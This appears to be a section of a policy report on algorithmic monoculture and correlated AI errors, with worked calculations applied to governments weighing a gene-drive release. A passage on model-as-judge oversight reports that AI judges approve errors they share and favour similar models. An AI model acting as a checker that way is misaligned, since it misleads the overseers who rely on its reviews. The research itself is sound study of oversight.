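This argument assumes that firms can tell when another source is better, and in the theorems they know how accurate each source is. Real firms can learn something from how their employees perform, but governments deciding on a new kind of irreversible step have no such record. Suppose one adviser misjudges 15.9% of releases and a better one 10.6%, which are the rates that correspond to errors with standard deviations of 1 and 0.8. By the usual formula for comparing two error rates, a government would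 need more than 600 settled cases from each adviser to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (calculated here), but it might face one such case in a generation.

In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, firms with limited interview slots see the same score for every applicant. If they all interview the top scorers, they waste many slots. When each firm can hold only a few interviews, strategic firms do nearly as well as a central planner, and up to N times as well as firms that follow the scores naively, where N is the number of firms. But to choose well, a firm has to know how many rivals are interviewing each applicant. Learning this from its own records would take an impractically large number of cases, often hundreds, so the paper concludes that the hiring platform has to publish the information. An AI company could likewise tell governments how many others had asked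 its model about a release, though the governments might not want it to.

Leaving the choice to AI agents may not help either. Ballestero and colleagues asked people and 16 language models open questions, such as naming a city, and rewarded some of them for giving a different answer from their partner. Pairs of people gave the same answer 4% of the time, two randomly paired models 8%, and two copies of one model 27%. The models' written reasoning often included the right strategy, picking something obscure, but two copies would still choose the same obscure answer. When the researchers had the models list up to 100 answers and then pick one at random, agreement between copies fell to 12%. So an actor that wants its AI agent to find overlooked options may need to tell it how.

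In the release case, the incentive to find an independent source can do harm. A government that doubts the shared model and consults its own experts may be acting sensibly, and in a hiring market this would help the group. But under the any-one-can-act rule, consulting its own experts nearly doubles the chance of a wrong release, as calculated earlier, unless the government also asks what the others found before it acts.

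### Pooling the estimates

A group can also share one algorithm that combines everyone's estimates. Hedden and Raghavan used simulations to compare this kind of ensemble with a plain monoculture and a polyculture. They drew a true value for each of 1,000 candidates from a standard normal distribution, and made each noisy estimate by adding a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the plain monoculture, all firms shared one noisy estimate of each candidate. In the polyculture, each firm had its own. In the ensemble monoculture, all firms shared the average of the polyculture firms' estimates. Hedden and Raghavan simulated two hiring processes, one in which firms took turns hiring one candidate each and one in which each firm filled ten jobs through a stable matching. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs for each number of firms.

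The ensemble always did best. Polyculture was close behind, and the plain shared algorithm trailed further back.

Polyculture beats the plain algorithm because it uses more information. If ten firms share one list, the tenth to hire has to take its tenth choice. With ten separate lists, most firms can take their first choice, and each first choice comes from a separate evaluation of all the candidates. The ensemble does better still because every hire draws on all ten estimates, whereas in a polyculture each firm uses only its own.

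On Hedden and Raghavan's scale, hiring the worst possible candidates scores 0, hiring the best scores 1, and hiring at random scores about 0.5. By a rough calculation, with many candidates, a plain shared algorithm with errors of 0.5 should score about 0.95 and an average of ten estimates about 0.99, a gain of only about 0.04. The gain is small because the estimates' errors are only half as spread out as the candidates' true values, so even the worst of the three systems picks good people. Pooling could help more if the estimates were noisier.

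Pooling also works for the yes-or-no question. Averaging the five governments' independent estimates reduces wrong releases to the 1.3% calculated earlier, and wrong delays are equally rare. The governments then always agree, so the decision rule doesn't affect either figure. No arrangement of five separate decisions at a threshold of zero makes both mistakes this rare.

Most of this advantage depends on the estimates being independent. If the five estimates come from AI models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, roughly what Li and Hai found between models from different families, the pooled estimate is wrong 11.3% of the time (calculated here), only slightly better than the 15.9% for a single model. The larger gain requires five sources that have learned about the mosquito in different ways.

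Such sources are expensive, and Hedden and Raghavan themselves raise this as a doubt about ensembles. One firm might give candidates a personality test while another studies their social media. Each source adds a little information that the other lacks, but a central developer may not find it worthwhile to collect both. Reproducing every hiring manager's judgment in an ensemble would require asking all of them, which might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to help, since a firm can profit from information that its rivals lack. Governments assessing a common danger have less to gain from private information, and each benefits from a better pooled estimate whether or not it paid for the research. As a result, five governments could easily all end up using the same assessment, the cheapest one.

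### Separate records and the better option

Hedden and Raghavan think the strongest objection to monoculture concerns what a group learns over time. A shared record can lead everyone to abandon the better of two options, as the previous section described. In their simulation of this danger, 1,000 people choose in turn, all starting from the same few trial results. Under monoculture each person sees all earlier results, while under polyculture people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results. At the end, an observer who can see every group's results tries to name the better option. The observer is wrong less often when there are more groups.

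The proof for long periods relies on each record eventually settling on one option for good. A single shared record sometimes settles on the worse option, and hardly anyone then tests the better one again. With separate records, the observer is misled only if every group settles on the worse option, because if at least one group settles on each option, both keep producing results. If a record has a 20% chance of settling wrongly, five fully independent records would all do so only about 0.03% of the time. The groups in the model share their first few results, so the gain from separate records is smaller than this example suggests. The observer gets this gain, but a group that has settled on the worse option stays there unless somebody shows it the other groups' results.

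In hiring, firms can't all pick the same person, which forces some exploration even under monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this too, with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, and assumed that every firm sees how every hire turns out. Polyculture still produced better hires than the plain shared algorithm and let an observer identify the best candidates more accurately afterwards. An ensemble that pooled the firms' initial information produced much better hires than either, and the observer could identify the best candidates about as well as under polyculture.

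They add that the problem may be mild in practice. Large platforms such as Google and Netflix deliberately show some results that look less promising, to learn about them. Small differences in taste, or a few users who ignore the recommendations, can be enough to keep people trying the better option.

None of this applies to irreversible trials. Separate records help because someone keeps trying an option that others have abandoned. This may keep a good malaria drug from being dropped after an unlucky first study. With a gene drive, however, it may mean that one government releases a mosquito the others have rejected, which is the unilateralist's curse again. Holding back also produces no evidence about what a release would do, no matter how many governments hold back or for how long.

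Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most learning algorithms with proven guarantees rely on trying everything and assume that every mistake is recoverable. These algorithms usually aim to shrink the average loss per round towards zero, which allows any number of serious mistakes. The paper instead considers the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round, which is the product of the chances for each round. An actor that is 99% safe each time has about a 61% chance of surviving 50 rounds, and it never observes the 99%, only that nothing has gone wrong yet.

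Their learner can't experiment safely, but it can ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in general, a learner either keeps asking at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would always have avoided one. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, and what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones, the learner can become almost as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often.

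The five governments would struggle to meet these conditions. The first release of a new kind of mosquito has few similar cases to learn from, and the obvious mentor is the AI model whose judgment is in question. They can still run repeated trials where the effects are reversible, as with caged populations and laboratory crosses. At that stage, they have good reason to keep their research programmes separate, so that they don't all drop a design after the same disappointing result. Before any release, they would need to pool their results so that one country's findings can correct another's mistakes.

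## Count the cases that every system gets wrong: outcome homogenization

One country's findings can correct another's mistake only if the two countries make different mistakes. A systemic failure is a case that every system in a group gets wrong, and the systems' accuracy figures don't show how common these cases are. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) imagine three companies that each wrongly reject two of the same ten excellent applicants, so each has a 20% error rate. If all three reject the same two applicants, those two get no offers, but if no two companies reject the same applicant, everyone gets at least two offers.

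### The measure

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, gave the first formal measure of outcome homogenization. It divides the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate that independent failures would produce:

H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here f₁ to fₖ are the failure rates of the k systems. The denominator is a null model, which gives the rate of systemic failure expected if the systems failed independently. Dividing by it corrects for accuracy, since inaccurate systems will often fail the same person by chance. H is 1 when systemic failures are as common as chance predicts, and 0 when there are none.

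In the paper's example, two models judge four people and each is wrong about two. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of people. If both are wrong about Alice and Bob, the observed share of people both get wrong is 50%, so H is 50% / 25% = 2. If one is wrong about Alice and Bob and the other about Angelique and Bernardo, they have no errors in common and H is 0.

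A group version of the measure uses each group's failure rates instead of each person's outcomes. Suppose Alice and Angelique are in one group, Bob and Bernardo are in the other, and both models fail Alice and Bob. Each model then fails half of each group, so the group measure is exactly 1 and doesn't show that both models failed the same two people.

The highest possible H depends on how accurate the systems are. Two systems that each fail half of all people can score at most 2, even if they fail the same people. Five governments that fully share an adviser with a 15.9% error rate would score about 1,600, the ratio calculated earlier for the unanimity rule. Bommasani and colleagues also describe an alternative measure that always lies between 0 and 1. For right-or-wrong outcomes, it is the share of the best system's failures that all the other systems repeat. They think it may suit cases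 where people can choose which system to use.

### Shared training data and shared base models

The 2022 paper used H to test the component sharing hypothesis, that systemic failures are more common when systems share training data or a base model. The first experiments used records of 1,000 German loan contracts and a US Census survey of 3.6 million people. For each person in the census data, one model predicted whether they had a job, another how their income compared with the poverty line, and a third whether they had health insurance. The models either all learned from the same sample of people or each learned from a separate sample of the same size from the same population. The researchers repeated this with four simple types of model and averaged 25 runs of each.

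Models trained on data from the same people generally had a higher H. Error rates were almost the same whether or not the models shared training data, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the difference in H. In the census data, homogenization was consistently higher for individuals than for racial groups, for which H stayed close to 1.

Sharing a base model had less predictable effects. In one experiment, models predicted from photographs of celebrities whether each person was wearing earrings or a necklace. Some models were trained only on these photographs. Others started from CLIP, a general image model trained on a much larger collection, which was either kept unchanged beneath a simple classifier or fully retrained. Contrary to the hypothesis, the models without a shared base were the most homogeneous. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that CLIP's broader training may have kept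 the other models from picking up quirks of the celebrity photographs.

Models that kept CLIP unchanged were more homogeneous than models that retrained it, and the same was true of text classifiers built on the language model RoBERTa. But a third method, which left 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged, produced about as much homogenization as retraining all of them. We therefore can't infer much about how far two advisers' errors overlap from how much of a base model they share. These experiments are also only indirect evidence about shared advice, because each model answered a different question about the person, whereas the five governments' advisers would all answer the same one.

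### Commercial systems

Toups and colleagues studied systems that answer the same question, using a 2020–2022 audit of commercial systems from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others. The audit covered eleven datasets and three tasks: judging the sentiment of a text, recognizing emotions in faces, and recognizing spoken commands. Three competing systems attempted each task. On every dataset, all three failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The table shows four of the datasets, with the second, fourth and fifth columns of figures calculated here from the published failure rates.

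| Dataset | Best system fails | All three fail, if independent | All three fail, observed | H | Share of the best system's failures that both others repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (sentiment) | 13.6% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3.0 | 32% |
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 4.9 | 59% |
| WAIMAI (sentiment) | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 | 59% |
| AMNIST (speech) | 1.5% | 0.001% | 0.2% | about 200 | 13% |

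The last two columns rank the datasets differently. H is about 40 times as high for AMNIST as for DIGIT, mainly because the AMNIST systems are so accurate that they would almost never all fail together if their failures were independent. But when the best AMNIST system fails, at least one of the others is right 87% of the time, compared with 41% for DIGIT. The last column is more useful to a government that wants to know whether a second adviser would catch the first one's mistakes.

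A high H doesn't prove that the systems share a component, because some cases may be hard for any system. Suppose half of all questions are so easy that nobody gets them wrong, and two advisers each miss 20% of the rest, independently. Each adviser fails 10% of the time overall, so the null model predicts that both fail 1% of the time. Both actually fail 2% of the time, so H is 2. Toups and colleagues chose not to correct for difficulty, because what is hard for one kind of judge may be easy for another. They easily labelled a sample of faces that all three systems had misread. For the five governments, a joint failure does the same damage whatever its cause, but changing suppliers would help less if the question is hard for every model.

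Improvements to individual systems did little for the people whom all of them failed. When a system improved from one year to the next, cases that both its rivals had got wrong made up 27% of the mistakes it could have corrected, but on average only 10% of those it did correct. Amazon's system once corrected 303 mistakes on the WAIMAI data, and none of them was a case that both rivals had got wrong. Five governments could therefore see all their models become more accurate while the hazards that every model misses stayed much the same.

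Human experts share errors too. Toups and colleagues compared AI models with board-certified dermatologists on images of skin disease. Both groups produced homogeneous outcomes, the dermatologists more so than the models. The models were more homogeneous on images of darker skin than on images of lighter skin, while the dermatologists' homogeneity was about the same for all skin tones. If the five governments replaced their AI models with their own scientists, those scientists might still all miss the same hazard.

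### One screening company, 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real decisions. It uses records of about 4.2 million job applications from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in a role from random people in pymetrics's database. The models recommended against 41.8% of applications on average, and employers were unlikely to consider those applicants.

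Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each application had independently had a 41.8% chance of being turned down, the figure would have been about 3% (this report's rough calculation, since the real rates vary by position). Only 522 people applied for ten positions, and 4% of them, about 20 people, got no recommendation. For every number of applications, the rate was higher than the researchers' baseline, which assumes independent decisions and accounts for the positions each person applied for.

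Few of these people had been assessed by exactly the same model twice. But pymetrics kept each applicant's game results for 330 days, so different models were applied to the same results. Five governments could make a similar mistake by giving five different AI models data from the same field trials.

The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, including many for jobs they had never applied for. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models. But nobody applies for every job, and when the simulation limited people to jobs connected to the ones they had chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. They would have needed only 10 if outcomes were independent.

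For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The rate of universal rejection was very close to what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be distinctive of centralized algorithmic screening. This comparison seems weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, which left employers little to agree about. Real applicants differ in ability, and employers that screen separately might still reject the same weak ones. Bommasani and colleagues have no independent measure of ability, so they can't tell how many of the universal rejections were mistakes.

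It does show that an average can hide a local problem. Across all positions, no racial group's recommendation rate fell below four-fifths of the highest group's, the threshold below which American regulators may start to investigate. When the researchers checked each position separately, the rate for Black applicants was significantly below that threshold in 10.6% of positions. An adviser with a good record over thousands of questions could likewise be unreliable on a particular topic, such as gene drives.

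### Is exclusion by everyone a separate wrong?

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an arbitrary rule can wrong people when it shuts them out across a whole field. They begin with a hiring manager who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces. The rule is silly, but in their view it doesn't wrong the people it excludes, because applicants have no general right to a sensible decision from each employer. Other managers have other quirks, so an applicant can try elsewhere. But if one algorithm replaces a thousand managers, its quirks can shut the same person out of a whole field of work. A harm that large needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none.

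On this view, the exclusion is wrong because it is systematic, which ordinary fairness tests can miss. An algorithm could have equal error rates for every protected group and still misjudge the same individuals at every firm. Creel and Hellman therefore recommend making decisions less uniform, for example by adding some randomness. The 2022 paper on measuring homogenization adds, drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, that people whom every employer, lender or school turns away can't take part in society as equals. Missing one job doesn't do this, so the measure counts only people whom every system fails.

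Hedden and Raghavan reply that when the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, a shared algorithm leaves no more people without work than separate ones do. Firms that use the same ranking don't all reject the same people, because once the first firm has hired its favourite, the next can hire the runner-up. In their example, two firms each hire one of three candidates using random rankings. Candidate C goes without a job in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings, a third of the time in both cases.

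They also consider whether monoculture is more likely to exclude a whole social group. One algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than ninety algorithms are to all share that bias, but separate algorithms can exclude people without ranking them last. Someone whom every firm ranks second will still be jobless if each firm has a different favourite. Using different algorithms also doesn't guarantee that people take turns being hired. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. If each firm hires its first choice, B doesn't get a job that year, or the next year if both firms reverse their rankings.

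This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture creates unemployment, but it doesn't fully address Creel and Hellman's concern, which is also about who loses out and why. In Peng and Garg's model of a labour market, for example, a shared score leaves some of the best applicants jobless, even though the number of jobs is unchanged. The answer is also about jobs, whereas the pymetrics study counts recommendations. A pymetrics model recommends everyone who scores above 0.5 and has no quota, so shared errors can increase the number of people without any recommendation. Hedden and Raghavan think a recommendation is usually worth little if it doesn't lead to a job.

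### From applicants to risk questions

The measure also applies to shared AI advice if we replace each person with a question about whether a step is safe, and each rejection with a wrong answer of "safe". A systemic failure is then a harmful step that every adviser labels safe.

Hedden and Raghavan's reply doesn't apply here because it depends on jobs being scarce. When one applicant loses a job because of a shared error, another gets it. But advisers can call any number of harmful releases safe, and a mistake about one mosquito doesn't produce a correct verdict on another. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, polyculture would leave fewer people jobless. They set this case aside because it would require more jobs under polyculture, but the five governments do use a fixed threshold.

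The moral argument doesn't carry over, because a risk question isn't owed fair treatment. Both cases involve the loss of a second chance, but whether the governments can use one depends, as before, on the decision rule. Under unanimity, H is how many times more often a harmful release goes ahead than it would with independent advisers. Under the any-one-can-act rule, the systemic failures that matter are good releases that every adviser wrongly calls dangerous.

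Anyone who applies the measure this way should count only steps that are actually harmful. Suppose a tenth of all proposed steps are harmful, and two advisers each independently miss 10% of those. Among harmful steps, both miss 1%, as the null model predicts, so H is 1. Over all steps, each adviser gives a false "safe" 1% of the time and both do so 0.1% of the time, but the null model predicts 0.01%. H is then 10, even though the advisers miss harmful steps independently.

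A fairly small test could reveal extreme overlap in advisers' errors. If five advisers each miss 15.9% of hazards and are tested on 20 known ones, the chance that all five miss at least one hazard in common is 97% if their errors are identical and 0.2% if they are independent (calculated here). But the test can include only known hazards, which the models may well have learned about in training.

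### More models or more data

*Monoculture Robust Learning* examines whether a developer with only one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. It calls such a joint failure a conjunctive error.

Ideally, each model would be trained on its own independent dataset. If a model trained this way gets a certain case wrong with probability q, then t such models will all get it wrong with probability qᵗ. If q is 10%, five models will all fail on that case 0.001% of the time.

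When all five models are trained on a single dataset, their joint failure rate depends on the source of the 10%. Training usually involves random choices, such as the starting values of a model's parameters, which are set by a number called a seed. If one seed in ten leads to the wrong answer, training five models with new seeds brings the joint failure rate down to 0.001% again. If instead one dataset in ten lacks the examples needed to get the case right, all five models fail together whenever the developer has such a dataset, and the joint failure rate stays at 10%. The accuracy of a single model is the same in both situations.

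New seeds provably help if the training method is *replicable*, meaning that the same seed usually gives the same answer even when the dataset changes. For a single case, let ρ (not the error correlation used earlier) be the highest probability that two datasets give different answers with the same seed. If changing the dataset rarely changes the answer, most of the variation between models must come from the seed. The proof uses a grid with a row for each seed and a column for each dataset, where each cell records whether the resulting model gets the case right.

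1. Each row has a usual answer. A row whose usual answer is wrong must be wrong at least half the time, so no more than a share 2q of the rows can be like this.
2. Because the method is replicable, most columns depart from the usual answers in only a few rows. With probability at least 1 − √ρ, the developer's dataset does so in no more than a share √ρ of them.
3. With such a dataset, each new seed fails with probability at most 2q + √ρ, so k models all fail with probability at most (2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

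If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, all five models fail together at most 0.03% of the time, for at least 90% of datasets (calculated here). The theorem doesn't cover the remaining datasets, which may be the ones that are missing something. Replicable training also needs a lot of data, so a developer who wants only a few models would usually do better to collect more data and split it among the models.

For errors that come from missing data, the paper proves a lower bound on how much data is needed. Imagine a long list of items, exactly one of which is dangerous. Each training example names a random item and says whether it is dangerous. If the dangerous item never comes up, the models see only safe ones and can't tell it apart from the others they haven't seen. An accurate model can't call many items dangerous, because nearly all of those warnings would be false. Several models can each pick out a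 few different items, but there is still at least an even chance that none of them picks the right one. (This holds if the number of models is below 1/(2ε), where ε is the error rate allowed for each. With an error rate of 1%, that means fewer than 50 models.)

Joint failure is therefore rare only when there is enough data that the dangerous item is seldom missing. To bring the joint failure rate down to γ, the amount of data must grow at least in proportion to log(1/γ). Suppose 1% of cases involve a certain hazard. The chance that N random examples include none of them is 0.99ᴺ, or 37% for 100 examples. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 460 examples, and reducing it to 0.01% takes about 920. Training more models on the same examples doesn't change these figures.

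This result assumes the worst case, in which a model can infer nothing about unseen items from those it has seen. A real AI model might work out an unfamiliar danger from its knowledge of ecology or a similar case in another species, but the bound shows that no training method can guarantee this. The less a new hazard resembles recorded ones, the closer the governments are to the worst case.

A danger absent from all training data is an even harder problem. If a hazard makes up a share p of the cases in a source, N examples from that source miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. When p is zero, this probability is 1 for any N, so collecting more examples from the same source doesn't help. For example, before the first release of a new kind of mosquito, no archive contains records of its effects on an ecosystem. If five governments each commissioned a model based on the same published research,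 they would have what the paper calls "false security unless backed by genuinely independent data streams". They would need new observations, such as from caged mosquito populations in different climates.

If they can't get more data, they could split what they have. *Monoculture Robust Learning* uses an earlier theorem to show that two models trained on separate halves of a dataset can have a better guarantee against failing together than one model trained on all of it and used twice. The result assumes that some rule the models could learn is exactly right. Each model will probably be less accurate on its own because it sees less data, so splitting makes sense only if one correct warning is enough to stop a release.

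## Test whether different AI models make the same errors

A developer can train models on separate data, but a government can only choose among the models that companies offer, and it seldom knows what data they were trained on. Five governments that each used a different company's model would get five separate opinions only if the models made different mistakes. Toups and colleagues found that competing commercial systems failed together more often than would be expected by chance, but those systems did narrow tasks and dated from 2020 to 2022. Researchers have since compared hundreds of language models, but disagree about what the overlap in the models' errors means.

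### The same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 language models using three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Stanford's HELM had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had 349 models and 12,032 questions. For the third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairings, and the researchers rated 450 of those pairings for comparison.

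Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. A HELM question has three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, so models picking wrong options at random would agree only 12.7% of the time, but the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time. Nearly every pair of models on both leaderboards agreed more often than they would by picking at random.

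Some of this overlap comes from shared components. Two of Meta's models, one built from the other's language model, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, did so on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Comparing their answers would have revealed almost none of these shared errors.

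Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each shared feature adds to agreement. The last row of the table is this report's own calculation, which combines their published coefficients.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

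On HELM, which includes many well-known commercial models, high accuracy raises agreement between models about six times as much as coming from the same company does. Five governments that each chose a highly accurate model from a different company could therefore get much less variety than they hoped for.

Part of this effect may come from competence alone. Kim and colleagues point out that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth. A good model might rule out two implausible options and then choose the one plausible wrong answer. Two such models would choose the same wrong answer whenever both erred, even if they had nothing else in common.

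The measure also doesn't help with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a mosquito is safe. When two models are both wrong, they must have given the same wrong answer, so any pair would score 100%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes joint failure, the chance that both models are wrong when at least one is, from error agreement, the chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Joint failure is the quantity that matters for a decision to release. Error agreement would matter if the governments were choosing among several mosquito designs, because it affects whether they would all pick the same bad one.

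Using more varied models can also lead to worse decisions if those models are less accurate. Kim and colleagues used the résumé ratings to simulate a labour market. Firms that each used a recent model from one of five companies hired better people than firms that used a random mix of models. The recent models' errors were more alike, but their higher accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

### Correcting for accuracy

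Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, take a different approach. They count all agreement, right or wrong, and subtract what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When each model gives a single answer to questions with k options, chance agreement is

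p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' accuracies. The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option. If two models are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions, chance agreement is 64% + 1.3%, or 65.3%. If they actually agree 75% of the time, their similarity is 9.7 / 34.7, or 0.28. A score of 0 means that they agree as often as unrelated models would, and 1 means that they always agree. The full measure, which Goel and colleagues call CAPA, uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so a model that is 99% sure of an answer counts as different from one that is 51% sure of it.

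Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and it rose more steeply among models trained to follow instructions, the kind a government would consult. In one comparison between developers, similarity rose from between 0.02 and 0.04 before this training to about 0.16 or 0.17 after it. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may be using similar instruction data.

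Having one model check another's work is a common safeguard, but it is weaker when the models make similar errors. A model that checks answers using only its own knowledge will approve any mistake it would have made itself. In Goel and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge got higher scores, even after the researchers corrected for accuracy. A government that asked one company's model to review advice from another company's model could get a favourable review because the two models are similar.

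### How hard questions can look like shared errors

Every measure of excess agreement depends on what the analyst chooses to account for in the null model. Goel and colleagues account for accuracy but treat all questions as equally hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much this choice affects the measured excess.

Hard questions inflate the homogenization measure H, as shown earlier, and can inflate Goel and colleagues' measure in the same way. In an example calculated for this report, two models answer yes-or-no questions, half easy and half hard, and their errors on any given question are independent.

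| | Easy half | Hard half | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model is right | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Both are wrong | 0.25% | 20.25% | 10.25% |
| They agree | 90.5% | 50.5% | 70.5% |
| Agreement expected from accuracy | 90.5% | 50.5% | 62.5% |

Within each half, the models agree exactly as often as expected by chance. Over all the questions, they agree 8 percentage points more often than expected from their accuracy, and the formula above gives a similarity of 0.21. Both the extra agreement and the similarity score come entirely from mixing easy questions with hard ones.

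To allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues borrow a method from exam design called item response theory. The probability that model j gets question i right is

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier questions, and aᵢ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The method estimates all of these from the answers. Subtracting the predicted probability from each actual result leaves a residual, and two models show excess correlation if their residuals tend to move together.

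Jo and colleagues applied this to the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, with slightly different sets of models. When they treated all questions as equally hard, they found strong correlations, as the earlier studies had. When they let difficulty vary, the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Jo's co-authors include Nikhil Garg, who also co-wrote the study of correlated errors, and Manish Raghavan, who co-wrote the original theorem on monoculture.

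Goel and colleagues had also considered difficulty and concluded that it did not explain the trend, because average similarity was about the same on easy and hard questions, with a slight increase on the hardest. But similar averages do not directly show that similarity still rises with accuracy among questions of equal difficulty, and Goel and colleagues describe the analysis as preliminary.

The correction may also remove too much. In Jo and colleagues' main analysis, each answer option counts as a separate item. (They got similar results when they treated whole questions as items.) If almost every model picks the same wrong option, the method treats that option as a difficult item and predicts that the models will pick it. But shared wrong answers like this are what the five governments should fear. The analyst chooses whether to call one a hard question or a shared error, and this choice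 is the subjectivity in Jo and colleagues' title.

A joint failure does the same damage whatever its cause. In the two-model example, when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong 41% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if their errors were independent. A government that can't tell whether its question is easy or hard should use the 41%. Correcting for difficulty is still useful for deciding what to do about the overlap. If the overlap comes only from hard questions, it would be better to spend the money on new field research than on changing supplier.

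### Why a uniform group can look independent

The method has to infer a question's difficulty from how many models get it right, which goes wrong when the models are all alike. If a test includes only five copies of one model, and all five miss a question, the method rates that question as nearly impossible and predicts that every model will miss it, so their shared error doesn't look unusual. If the test also includes fifteen unrelated models, and twelve of them get the question right, then 60% of the twenty models have answered correctly and the question no longer looks impossible. If all twenty were equally able and independent, the five copies would have only about a 1% chance of all missing it, so their shared error now looks unusual.

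Jo and colleagues found this pattern in real data. When they analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the excess correlations looked like noise. As they added other companies' models, correlations among the OpenAI models appeared. The same thing happened with 40 closely related statistical models that predicted people's incomes from census data. In both cases, the method first rated many questions as extremely easy or extremely hard, and the ratings became less extreme as the group of models became more varied.

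HELM's models may therefore be independent once we allow for question difficulty, or they may all be so alike that the test can't detect the similarity. Jo and colleagues say they can't tell which. Results were clearer for the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has many more contributors. When Jo and colleagues allowed models to have two kinds of ability, the models formed two clusters. These roughly matched who had made the models and how, but not subjects such as mathematics or reading. Jo and colleagues conclude that this leaderboard contains some monoculture.

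Jo and colleagues prove that some null model can explain any pattern of right and wrong answers without shared errors, so a more complicated null model can't settle whether AI models make the same errors. Their proof describes each question by the exact list of models that get it right, which leaves no agreement to explain. In their data, excess correlation moved towards zero as they increased the number of kinds of ability in the null model to 64. An analyst therefore needs a reason from outside the data for choosing what the null model may account for.

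### Current models

The models in these leaderboard studies are now old, but newer tests also find that different models' errors overlap a good deal. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had AI judges choose the better of two answers, which is close in form to a yes-or-no question. Frontier models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. Using judges from different companies therefore added almost no independence, and six frontier judges were equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. The average correlation between frontier and open-weight judges was only 0.07.

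These figures describe how often the judges were wrong together. The tables in earlier sections use the correlation between the underlying errors (ρ), which is higher. If each judge is wrong 11% of the time, the average for the frontier judges, 0.42 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.7 and 0.07 to about 0.17 (calculated here). A ρ of 0.7 is somewhat higher than the 0.6 that Li and Hai measured between open models from different families.

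A less accurate adviser with different blind spots may catch more mistakes than a second frontier model. Suppose a frontier model misses 11% of harmful releases. Paired with another frontier model that also misses 11%, and with a correlation of 0.42 between their misses, both miss 5.3%. Paired with a weaker model that misses 25%, and with a correlation of 0.07, both miss only 3.7%. The weaker model is the better partner if both must approve a release. If either approval is enough, it is much the worse one, because the chance that at least one model approves a harmful release rises from 17% to 32%. (The 25% is an assumption, and all four results are calculated here.)

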